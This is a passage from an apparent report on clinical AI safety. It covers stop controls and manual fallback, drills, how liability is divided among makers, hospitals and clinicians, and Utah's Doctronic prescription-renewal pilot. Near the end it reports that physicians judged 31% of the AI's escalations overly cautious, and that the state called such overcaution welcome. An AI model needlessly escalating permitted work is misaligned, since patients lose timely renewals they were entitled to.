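The fourth step is easy to skip on a busy ward. Insulin keeps working for some time after it enters the body. If a nurse gave a dose 20 minutes earlier and the software has no record of it, the software may add more for the same high reading. The FDA therefore recommends that, before automatic control resumes, a device prompt users to enter any treatment they gave manually. Other systems need a similar check. An agent that ordered blood tests before the stop could order them again afterward unless someone compares its list with the orders staff placed in the meantime. ONC recommends written procedures for stopping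 and restarting data exchange between systems in an orderly way.

### Keeping the manual method usable

A manual fallback works only if staff can still do the work, and a nurse who joined the unit after the software arrived may never have calculated an insulin rate by hand. UTHealth Houston's *New guidance for ensuring AI safety in clinical care published in JAMA* summarises the advice that hospitals should have procedures for turning AI off and returning smoothly to manual work. A hospital can write such a procedure in an afternoon but needs continuous effort to keep 60 nurses able to follow it.

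The manual method can be simpler than the software. A printed table that gives an insulin rate for each range of blood sugar controls sugar less precisely, but a nurse can learn it in a few minutes and use it when she is tired. Each nurse could also practice by managing the first hour of one patient's treatment by hand every month, which does the patient little harm if she tests often. The hospital should set a minimum number of staff on each shift who have done this recently. If it has used the software to justify employing fewer nurses, it should check that the remaining ones could treat every patient by hand within the time budget.

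### Drills

Drills show whether the figures in the budget are realistic. The FDA recommends that makers who rely on users to spot and stop an unsafe condition provide test results showing that users can do so. It also suggests letting trainees experience automation failures, including alarms that do not sound. ONC wants hospitals to train and test their staff on outage procedures. A maker's tests cannot show how long takeover lasts on a particular ward at night, so the hospital has to measure that itself.

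In the intensive care unit, a drill could use a spare pump, an invented patient and a version of the software that gives a slowly rising overdose. As with planted errors, staff know that drills take place but not when. An observer times detection, decision, propagation and takeover separately to find which step needs repair. If detection took 35 of 50 minutes, the alarm needs work. If takeover took that long, the nurse may have been searching for the printed table. The observer also checks whether the nurse set the correct rate by hand.

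Technicians can test other parts without involving the ward. They can disconnect the network to see whether the pumps switch to their preset rates on time, and press the hospital-wide stop while the pumps are delivering fluid into empty containers. They should repeat these tests after every update, because a new version may change how the software responds to a stop.

A few successful drills cannot rule out frequent failures. Even after ten in a row, the true failure rate could still be about one in four. The hospital can learn more from each drill by running it under difficult conditions, such as during a shift change, on a weekend night or with several patients at once.

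Real stops provide further evidence. ONC recommends an in-depth review of unexpected outages that last more than 24 hours. That threshold is sensible for health records but far too long for a system that controls insulin. The unit should review every unplanned stop that lasted more than half the time to harm, here 30 minutes, even if no patient was injured. It should also review stops that turned out to be unnecessary, but without blaming the person who pressed the button, because blame will make other nurses hesitate to press it.

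## Assigning responsibility for correct use

The nurse who presses a stop control usually had no part in choosing the system, testing it or setting its thresholds. The manufacturer, the hospital and the clinicians therefore have to agree before the system is released which of them does each of these tasks. Otherwise each may assume that another is doing it, and after an injury, whoever last handled the case is likely to be blamed.

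Responsibility can mean a duty to act before harm occurs, such as testing a model on local patients. It can also mean liability, the legal obligation to compensate a patient afterwards. The EU's AI Act directly regulates only the duties. But *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) points out that the Act also influences liability, because someone with a duty to oversee a system is more likely to answer for its errors.

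### Dividing the tasks by control

A sensible rule is to give each task to whoever can best reduce the risk. According to Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld argued in 2024, as president of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, that responsibility belongs with whoever is best placed to mitigate the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed an economic version of the rule in 1970, in which liability falls on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost.

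Suppose a laboratory starts reporting lactate in different units, which makes a sepsis score wrong. The maker could have programmed the software to reject implausible values, and the laboratory could have warned the software's owner with one email. A nurse would have to recalculate every score by hand to notice. Making the nurse responsible for catching the error would take the most work and prevent the fewest errors.

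In the table, the party that leads must make sure that the task gets done, even if others do part of the work.

| Task | Maker | Deployer | Clinician | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating locally | Provides a silent mode and its own results by patient group | Leads: tests the system and decides whether to use it | Judges doubtful cases | Checks the maker's evidence before sale, if the system is a device |
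| Training users | Explains known failures | Leads: gives staff time and tests what they learned | Declines to use a tool they do not understand | Checks the instructions for use |
| Reviewing outputs | Shows sources and missing data | Limits the volume and opens the records | Leads, for their own patients | Asks for evidence that review works |
| Watching performance | Compares all sites | Leads, at its own site | Reports odd cases | Looks for patterns across makers |
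| Pulling the stop control | Leads, for all users | Leads, for a ward or site | Leads, for one patient | Orders a withdrawal if the maker does not act |
| Reporting harm | Warns other hospitals and the regulator | Leads: informs the maker and the authority | Tells the hospital at once | Investigates and publishes warnings |
| Telling patients | Supplies a plain description | Leads: decides what patients must hear and when | Explains the AI's part in this patient's care | Sets the legal minimum |

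The hospital leads on local validation because it controls the patients, scanners and data feeds that the test needs. The maker of the kidney model in Toronto could not have found the difference in file format from its original images alone. A small clinic without a statistician can pay a university to run the test or share a statistician with its neighbours. The clinic should still make the final decision itself, since it can refuse to switch the system on.

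The hospital controls the rota, so it should give staff time for training. The maker knows most about how the system fails, so it should supply examples of real errors as well as operating instructions. Clinicians can decline to use a tool they do not understand, but only if the hospital accepts their refusal.

Clinicians take the lead in reviewing outputs because they can examine the patient and ask questions. For example, Adam Hart saw a dialysis catheter that the sepsis alert did not take into account. But the hospital decides how many outputs a clinician must check in an hour, and the maker decides whether the clinician can reach the evidence in one click. A clinician who lacks either time or evidence does not control the risk, so the duty should return to whoever withheld the time or evidence.

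A clinician treating individual patients can't see that a score has begun to miss more cases, so the hospital has to count them. The maker can compare sites and may recognise a fault that causes only one injury at each of 50 hospitals. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because opaque systems make flaws hard to identify. AdvaMed, the US device makers' association, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Opacity does make it hard to find the cause of a fault, but a hospital can count missed septic patients without knowing how the model works.

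Each party's authority to stop the system depends on how widely it can act. A nurse can see that one patient is in danger, but only the maker can reach every hospital. Reports of harm go from the clinician to the hospital and then to the maker. The clinician usually sees the injury first, the hospital can connect it with other injuries, and the maker can warn hospitals where the fault has not yet hurt anyone. The hospital leads the reporting because it has the patient's record and, in many cases, a legal duty to report.

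Hospitals should set the policy on telling patients about the use of AI, because if each doctor decides alone whether to mention it, two patients with the same scan may hear different things. Only the clinician can explain to a particular patient why they followed or rejected the system's output. When a patient uses a system without a clinician, the maker has to provide the explanation through the product.

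The principle of control has a weakness, because parties can choose to have less control. A maker that collects no data from hospitals cannot monitor its product, and a hospital that never asks for error rates does not know them. If responsibility depended only on the control a party actually had, both could reduce their responsibility by staying uninformed. It should depend on the control each party could reasonably have had.

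### The liability sink

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a white paper from the University of York and its partners, describes clinicians as potential "liability sinks" for AI. A clinician in this position absorbs the liability for harm that began with other people's decisions about a system's design or purchase, even though the clinician cannot change those decisions and often cannot examine the system. Adding a human check at the end of an automated process can therefore protect the company more than the patient.

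The white paper draws on simulated consultations with NHS clinicians. Diabetes specialists decided whether to move a patient to insulin, and obstetrics specialists decided whether to advise a caesarean. Actors played the patients, and the researchers imitated an AI tool. They compared six designs that gave different amounts of information and direction. Some only presented information, others recommended a treatment, and in one the AI dealt with the patient first and the clinician later approved or vetoed its decision. Each clinician held three consultations, each with a different, randomly chosen design. A second group of clinicians then read the transcripts and judged whether the decisions were appropriate, much as expert witnesses would.

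Clinicians and actors all agreed that the clinician would be liable, whatever happened. Their agreement is evidence of what people expect, but a court might decide differently. The expectation still affects care, because a doctor who expects to be blamed may avoid a useful tool. The "off-switch" in the paper's title refers to clinicians refusing to use AI, not to a control that halts it.

Giorgetti and colleagues use a similar image, the "liability sponge", which they take from Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang. They imagine a clinic that introduces software that gets better results than its doctors. The clinic reduces the doctors' role to checking outputs and, because checking is quicker, gives each doctor more patients. Most of the doctors come to accept whatever the software suggests. A court can divide damages among several parties, but the doctor may be held liable for a share out of proportion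 to their influence on the decision. This partly shields the software's maker and the clinic, which designed the workflow.

The Sunday doctor in the invented case described earlier, who had to sign 30 AI-drafted discharge summaries without access to the notes, is a liability sink. Under the division in the table, the hospital is mainly responsible for a drug missing from a summary, because it withheld the records and the authority to change the text. The maker shares responsibility if it knew that its software omitted medication changes and did not warn the hospital. The doctor bears some responsibility because she could have refused to sign and called the consultant. But the hospital should expect few people to refuse when doing so would delay 30 discharges.

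The Medical Protection Society, which helps doctors and dentists with the cost of negligence claims, set up the MPS Foundation, which paid for the York research. The foundation endorses the white paper and passes on its advice to buyers that either the AI system should have product liability cover for harmful recommendations, or the contract should make the company indemnify the clinician or share the loss. The society has a financial interest in this advice, since it pays less when makers cover more of the loss. The proposal is still fair where the maker's design caused the error, because the maker can spread the cost over all its customers and can correct the fault.

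### Following a wrong output, rejecting a right one

A doctor can harm a patient by following an AI's wrong advice or by rejecting its correct advice. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, Medical Law Review, 2026) examines both situations under English law. Negligence depends on whether the doctor's choice was reasonable, and a reasonable choice can turn out to be wrong. Under the Bolam test (1957), doctors are not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The Bolitho case (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. The patient must prove that the doctor fell below the standard and that this probably caused the harm.

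Suppose an AI tool recommends a normal dose of a blood thinner, the doctor prescribes it and the patient bleeds. If the patient's record showed severe kidney failure and the doctor did not open it, few responsible colleagues would defend the prescription. The patient would have a much weaker case against the doctor if the dose looked right and the error lay in data the doctor could not see. In the thyroid example, the doctor rejects an AI warning about a nodule that later proves cancerous. The court would ask whether a competent specialist could reasonably have taken the nodule for a cyst, because the AI being right would not by itself make the doctor negligent.

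Michael Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors in some fields to use them. Berz disagrees, partly because good test results may not carry over to real clinics and partly because a high average can hide harm to minorities. For example, software might be right for 95% of patients in the majority but only 60% of those in a minority that makes up a tenth of all patients. Its overall accuracy would be 91.5%, compared with 85% for a doctor who is equally accurate for both groups. Requiring the doctor to follow the software would raise the number of errors in the minority from 15 to 40 per 100 patients.

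Berz concludes that duties to use or follow AI arise only when an institution has endorsed the tool and doctors have enough information about it. They need some of this information before adoption, such as how makers tested the tool, and some with each output, so they can judge whether the output makes sense for the patient. This is a good standard for hospitals, but courts can go further. Under the Bolitho test, a judge can find that accepted practice is out of date. Courts have used it to question doctors who did not refer patients for available tests when the risk was small but the possible harm was serious. Courts also give weight to national guidelines, and a doctor who departs from one needs an explanation. If a guideline recommended an AI tool, ignoring the tool without a reason would become risky.

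Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in JAMA in 2019 that the legally safest course for American doctors was to provide standard care whatever the AI recommended. That encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, so they lose most of its benefit in unusual cases. *The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025) notes that the standard of care may itself come to include AI, which may change the incentive.

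In the study of drafted messages by Biro and colleagues, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. A doctor who sent a draft with a similar error could cite this to argue that most colleagues would have done the same, but the argument would have limited force because the Bolam test protects practices that responsible doctors accept, not common lapses. The same figures are strong evidence against a hospital that knew about them and still relied on review as its only safeguard.

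A claim against a maker or a hospital may depend on records. Berz argues that courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information within its control, so neither should benefit from a system's opacity. A hospital should therefore store the software version, the inputs, the output and what the screen showed the clinician. Without a record of the screen, nobody can establish whether a warning was visible.

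### Experiments with mock jurors

In the US, a jury often decides whether a doctor was negligent. In a 2021 experiment with 2,000 American adults, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how laypeople judge such cases. Participants read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system, followed or rejected it, and harmed the patient. The advice was either standard care or an unusual treatment. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care offered doctors no similar protection. Jurors may therefore be more open to AI advice than the analysis by Price and colleagues suggests.

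In a 2025 experiment published in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. For each disease, the scans and the injury stayed the same, but the AI's role varied. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| AI's part in the case | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
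|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Nobody used AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Participants judged the radiologist clearly more harshly for ignoring a correct flag. The radiologist was judged only slightly less harshly when the AI made the same mistake, and the small differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong generally made them more lenient. Hospitals should therefore know the false alarm rate of their tools at the time of each decision. Dismissing a flag is easier to defend when only one flag in eight is right, as with the first Epic Sepsis Model.

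The participants read short descriptions online, without expert witnesses, a judge's instructions or deliberation with other jurors, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. But they suggest why a doctor might follow AI advice against their own judgement. Suppose a specialist rejects 100 AI flags and is right about 98. The 98 patients who avoided a needless biopsy have no reason to sue, while the other two may have a strong case. The MPS Foundation advises clinicians not to defer to AI just to avoid blame. That is good advice, but it would be easier to follow if hospitals promised to defend staff who record a clinical reason for rejecting an output.

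### The AMA's division of responsibilities

The AMA published an issue brief on liability for clinical AI in late October 2026. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when they have no say in much of the development and deployment.

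In November the AMA turned this into a call for state and federal laws, which Bettelheim summarises:

- Physicians who use an AI product as intended would have protection from liability if it injures a patient.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data.
- Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that require physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

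The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may be unable to verify. The AMA is right that a malpractice claim against the physician would do little to prevent this error. The rule on required use is also sound, because an organisation that takes away the physician's choice of tool takes over part of the control.

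The protection for use "as intended" depends heavily on who writes the intended use. If a maker stated that physicians must independently verify every output, any physician who missed an error would have used the product incorrectly, and the protection would be worthless. A vague statement, however, might let a physician claim protection for almost any use. The law would need to require instructions that a competent physician can follow in the time available.

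The AMA has sought to limit physicians' liability for years, and its position has become more detailed. In 2019 it argued that developers were "in the best position to manage issues of liability" arising from system failure or misdiagnosis, as MedTech Dive reported. In its 2025 comments on the federal AI action plan, it asked for liability to be "appropriately apportioned" and said that uncertainty about liability made physicians hesitate to adopt AI. The 2026 framework improves on these positions by giving more attention to hospitals, since many failures arise from local thresholds and staffing. However, the AMA represents physicians, and its proposal would move costs away from its members. The insurance requirement is therefore essential, because a law that protects physicians without ensuring that someone else can pay would leave injured patients worse off.

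### The medical boards and autonomous AI

State medical boards license and discipline US physicians, and the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) gives the boards guidance. In 2024 the FSMB published principles on AI that focus on the physician who uses it. Ehrenfeld objected that the principles created a new duty and made physicians solely liable for harm from AI tools.

That approach does not work if no physician takes part in the decision. In December 2026 the FSMB issued recommendations on AI that itself delivers medical services, for example by diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, reports that the federation wants tighter oversight and accountability for such tools, with standards like those for physicians. The recommendations have no force until state boards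 adopt them, but adoption could have major consequences for companies that build autonomous systems.

Physician-level standards are attractive because a patient should not receive less protection when software replaces a doctor, but they are harder to apply to software. A board can question a physician, require retraining or suspend a licence, and the physician has a career to lose. To oversee software, the board would need a company or a named medical director to hold accountable, access to the logs, and the power to halt the system throughout the state. A software fault can also recur with every similar patient, whereas a doctor's lapse may happen only once. A state that adopts the recommendations should therefore judge the system on its error rate across all patients as well as on individual complaints.

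The AMA and the FSMB now seem closer than they were in 2024, at least on autonomous systems, but they differ in their tools. Liability may take years to compensate an injured patient, whereas a regulator can stop a dangerous service before the next patient uses it.

### Makers that accept liability

Digital Diagnostics accepted liability for its AI long before these proposals. Its software examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In 2018, when the company was called IDx, the software became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the FDA. A primary-care clinic takes the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, without a doctor reading the images first. The company carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the software's diagnostic performance. Doctronic, the company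 behind Utah's prescription pilot, has also bought malpractice insurance for its AI.

It is reasonable for the software's maker to accept liability for wrong results because it chose the training data, the threshold and the camera. The clinic uses the software because its staff cannot read retinal images, so they could not catch a wrong result by checking the images themselves. The maker also has a commercial reason to accept liability, since few family doctors would otherwise buy a product that makes diagnoses outside their expertise.

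The maker's promise has limits. In the trial that led to its authorisation, the software found 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. If a clinic tests 1,000 patients and 100 have such disease, the software will miss about 13 and wrongly refer about 80. A patient among the 13 may have no claim if the software performed as the maker said it would. The clinic also remains responsible for its own errors before and after the diagnosis, such as testing someone with sudden vision loss, who needs a specialist whatever the software finds, or forgetting to send the referral.

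This model suits narrow tasks with a clear result. It is much harder to apply to a tool that drafts discharge summaries, because the maker can't set one accuracy figure for every kind of omission and a doctor usually edits the text. Sharing liability makes more sense in such cases than assigning all of it to one party.

### Contracts that return the risk to the hospital

Unlike Digital Diagnostics, many makers use their terms of service to pass liability to the customer. The KevinMD opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) describes terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. It argues that disclaiming all liability was acceptable for software that scheduled appointments but not for software that writes suicide risk assessments. It also advises investors to ask companies how they divide liability between platform and clinician,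 since founders who can answer have thought about how their product might fail.

A licence agreement that leaves final medical decisions to doctors can protect a developer in court. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because of such an agreement. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are nevertheless concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. Hospitals should not rely on that trend when they sign a contract.

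An indemnity clause can reverse a court's division of blame. Suppose a court awards a patient $2 million and holds the maker responsible for half, the hospital for 30% and the doctor for 20%.

| Contract | Maker pays | Hospital and doctor pay |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $1 million | $1 million |
| Hospital indemnifies the maker in full | Nothing | $2 million |
| Maker indemnifies the hospital and doctor, up to $200,000 | $1.2 million | $800,000 |
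| Maker indemnifies the hospital and doctor in full | $2 million | Nothing |

The cap in the third contract leaves the hospital and doctor with most of their original share. The fourth would cover too much, including the hospital's own failures, such as ignoring a known fault, and so weaken the hospital's reason to prevent them. A better clause would make the maker pay for harm from defects when the hospital stayed within the limits of use, and the hospital pay for harm from its own configuration and staffing. Even that clause would offer little protection if the maker had no insurance and went bankrupt.

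Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, makers of software, including AI, cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to injured patients, although a contract may still require a hospital to reimburse the maker. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It also helps patients obtain evidence and, in some complex cases, lets courts presume that a product was defective. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI, so claims against doctors and hospitals still depend mostly on national law.

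Before signing, the hospital should compare the contract with how its staff will work. Suppose the terms require a clinician to verify every output, and the hospital expects 1,000 drafts a day but provides eight hours of review. That leaves about 29 seconds per draft, so the hospital will probably breach the terms on the first day. It should negotiate different terms, reduce the number of drafts or employ more reviewers. The contract should also give the hospital access to logs after an injury and prompt warning of faults that the maker finds elsewhere.

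### The duties clinicians should keep

Clinicians should still bear some responsibility. A doctor who could never be liable for following AI would have less reason to spend two minutes opening a record, and some errors are visible only to the person in the room. Patients also need someone who can explain a decision and take their wishes into account. The AMA itself accepts that physicians have continuing duties. In September 2026, it and the Digital Medicine Society published a list of "five enduring responsibilities for physicians", according to Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026). The AMA's training material, *Do these 5 things to ensure AI is used ethically, safely*, tells clinicians to learn when to use a tool and how much to trust it, and warns that they can be liable for decisions informed by AI.

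The York recommendations, as the MPS Foundation presents them, are more specific. Clinicians should ask for training that covers a tool's scope, limits and decision thresholds. They should use AI only within their own expertise, and consult a colleague when they lack that expertise rather than rely on the tool. They should consider the output alongside other information, and reject it if it seems wrong or less than the best option for the patient. They should also use their judgement about whether to tell patients that AI was used, and ask their organisation for explicit guidance on when they must tell them.

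The rule about expertise conflicts with one of AI's main attractions, bringing specialist skills to places without specialists. The retinal software would be useless if only people who could read retinal images were allowed to use it. The rule makes sense for tools that depend on a clinician to catch their errors. With an autonomous tool, the maker needs to accept responsibility for the diagnosis, and the clinician is responsible for choosing suitable patients, taking usable images and acting on the result.

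A hospital can test whether a duty is fair by asking whether a competent clinician, with the information and time available, would probably have prevented the harm. Testing reviewers with planted errors can supply part of the answer. If reviewers catch most wrong doses, a doctor can reasonably be expected to notice one, but if they rarely notice a missing warning, blaming the doctor who overlooks the next one will not make patients safer, and the hospital or maker has to change the system. A clinician who notices a recurring fault still has a duty to report it, and a nurse who sees a patient in danger still has a duty to press stop.

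## Releasing in stages: the Utah prescription pilot

A staged release begins with a few patients and close human review, and relaxes the review only while the results stay good. This limits how many people a hidden fault can injure and tests whether the maker, deployer and clinicians do what they agreed to do. Utah's pilot with Doctronic is a useful example because the contract, early results and main objections are public. The pilot aims to let software renew prescriptions without a doctor, but for at least the first seven months a physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

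### What the agreement permits

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for a company for a limited time and study what happens. Its contract with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite its title. The state's Division of Professional Licensing also signed, and promised not to penalise Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise prescription renewals as long as the company keeps to the terms. It also promised not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on such renewals, which removes one way they could become a liability sink. Patients keep their right to sue.

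The software may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it to a Utah resident. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The contract lists 192 permitted drugs and excludes everything else, including all controlled substances. The list ranges from melatonin and vitamin E to blood thinners such as apixaban. Patients must see a clinician after a certain number of renewals, but the contract leaves that number to the accepted standard of care for each drug.

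A renewal takes five steps:

1. An outside identity service confirms who the patient is, which also stops people from collecting extra supplies through several accounts.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks that the name matches.
3. The software queries Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
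4. The chatbot asks about the drug and its dose, the reason for taking it, whether it works, side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, allergies, and symptoms.
5. The software applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case.

The first three steps enforce limits of use with data the patient can't easily get wrong, but the fourth depends on what the patient knows and chooses to mention. For example, a patient whose kidney function has declined since the last blood test may not know it and may answer that nothing has changed.

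The software must call in a physician when a case is too complex, when information conflicts or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians. The contract does not require anyone to tell the doctor who first prescribed the drug about the renewal. An automatic message would take little effort, and it would reach the person most likely to know whether the patient was supposed to stop taking the drug.

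### The three phases, in the text and in the press

The contract relaxes physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it | Share of requests approved, agreement with physicians, successful transmission to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | Also how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
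| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, escalated cases every quarter, the whole system every year | Also patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

Several published accounts differ from the contract. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, says the same but gives random checks of about 10% as the next step, omitting phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* matches the contract.

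The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, so 250 reviews per class would mean 2,250 in all. The contract actually requires 250 patients for the whole list. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If requests were spread evenly over the list, physicians would see six or seven patients on these drugs before phase two began. Even if they found no errors in seven patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be one in three.

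The Office's director can change the phases by amending the plan in writing. But the state's April 2026 description still has clinicians reviewing renewals after issue in phase two, in line with the contract. The state says this review happens "soon" after issue, but the contract sets no deadline, and a patient can collect a prescription within the hour. A day's delay would do little harm for most of these drugs, because the patient is already taking them, but it could be too long for someone on a blood thinner who has just started bleeding.

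### No pass marks, and a stop without a fallback

The contract lists measures but sets no thresholds Doctronic must meet. Under a literal reading, the company moves to phase two after the 250th patient, regardless of how often physicians agreed with the software. The state has since added that Doctronic must first show "consistent safety", but it has not set a number for that either.

Utah corrected this in its next agreement. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A pass mark is especially useful here because the Office's objectives, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, include both protecting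 the public and fostering innovation. Without one, officials must weigh the two afresh each time a company wants to move to the next stage.

The power to end the pilot is much clearer. Either the Office or Doctronic may terminate the agreement at any time and for any reason, so the Office doesn't have to prove that anyone came to harm. Doctronic loses its protection when notice arrives. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the Office can also demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. The agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, so without an extension it ran out in late October 2026.

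Termination is an incomplete stop control, however, because it makes further renewals unlawful but does not halt the software. The contract does not specify how quickly Doctronic must switch it off, what happens to approvals already on their way to a pharmacy, or who renews the next prescription. The company could also withdraw for commercial reasons and leave its patients with the same problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A patient in that group whose apixaban runs out may stop taking it, which raises the risk of a stroke. A safe state for this system would therefore include an appointment and, if a physician approves it, a last 30-day supply.

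### What a clean record would prove

Suppose physicians review the first 250 cases and find no serious error. To see how reassuring this is, let *p* be the true rate of serious errors. The probability of finding none in *n* independent cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

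*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which for large *n* is close to 3/*n*, the rule applied earlier to the wrist software. For 250 cases, *p* is about 1.2%, and for 1,250 cases it is about 0.24%.

This assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles.

| Cases with no serious error found | Highest plausible rate if reviewers notice every error | If they notice half |
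|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Even after a perfect phase one, there could therefore be up to about 12 serious errors among the 1,000 patients in phase two, who receive their drugs before anyone checks. If phase two were perfect as well, a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year could still make up to 240 serious errors annually. The true figures could be far lower or even zero.

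The monthly sample in phase three would be slow to reveal a problem of that size. At 10,000 renewals a month, an error rate of 0.24% means 24 serious errors. A 5% sample contains 500 renewals and would include one of the 24 on average, but none in about three months out of ten. A 10% sample would miss them all in about one month out of eleven. Sampling blood thinners and steroids heavily and vitamins lightly would be better, and the contract neither requires nor forbids this.

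The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones. People who try a new chatbot in its first months may be younger and healthier than those who start using it after their pharmacy recommends it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its memorandum that nobody knows how much users self-select.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the rest. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one physician agreed with 97% of these renewals. Physicians considered 69%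 of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but the second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal without more information | 22 |
| The AI escalated the case and the physician agreed | 193 |
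| The AI escalated the case and the physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, called the results "very reasonable" and quoted the 97%. That figure is biased in the software's favor because the second physician saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the software, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Suppose the second physician had reviewed every recommended renewal and, like the first, questioned 9% of them, with both questioning the same 3%. Each physician would then have questioned 6% that the other accepted, and both would have accepted only 85%.

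On the same assumption, the two physicians would agree with each other in 88% of cases, slightly less often than the first agreed with the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the state prepared for its medical board, similarly reports that reviewers agree with the software about as often as they agree with one another. So 91% is not a bad result, even though it would have failed Legion's test. These figures also suggest that 98% agreement may be hard to reach unless reviewers defer to the software, so a high score could be a sign of automation bias. A limit on serious errors would be a safer test than a minimum rate of agreement.

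Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been conscientious, but they were judging their employer's product, and each unnecessary escalation takes time from one of the company's physicians. The sample was also small. If the 91% came from 100 renewals, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%.

A more basic limit is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the software and both physicians would have reached the same wrong decision. A stronger test would give reviewers the patient's full medical record for a sample of cases and count how often the record changed their decision.

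Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests in response to the overcautious cases. That would help some of the 87 patients in every 1,000 who saw a physician unnecessarily, but it would also change the system being tested. If the company lowers its threshold after 200 patients, a physician's approval of those 200 is little evidence about the borderline cases that the software now approves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does not seem to be pressing for this change, since its data sheet described overcaution in a new system as welcome.

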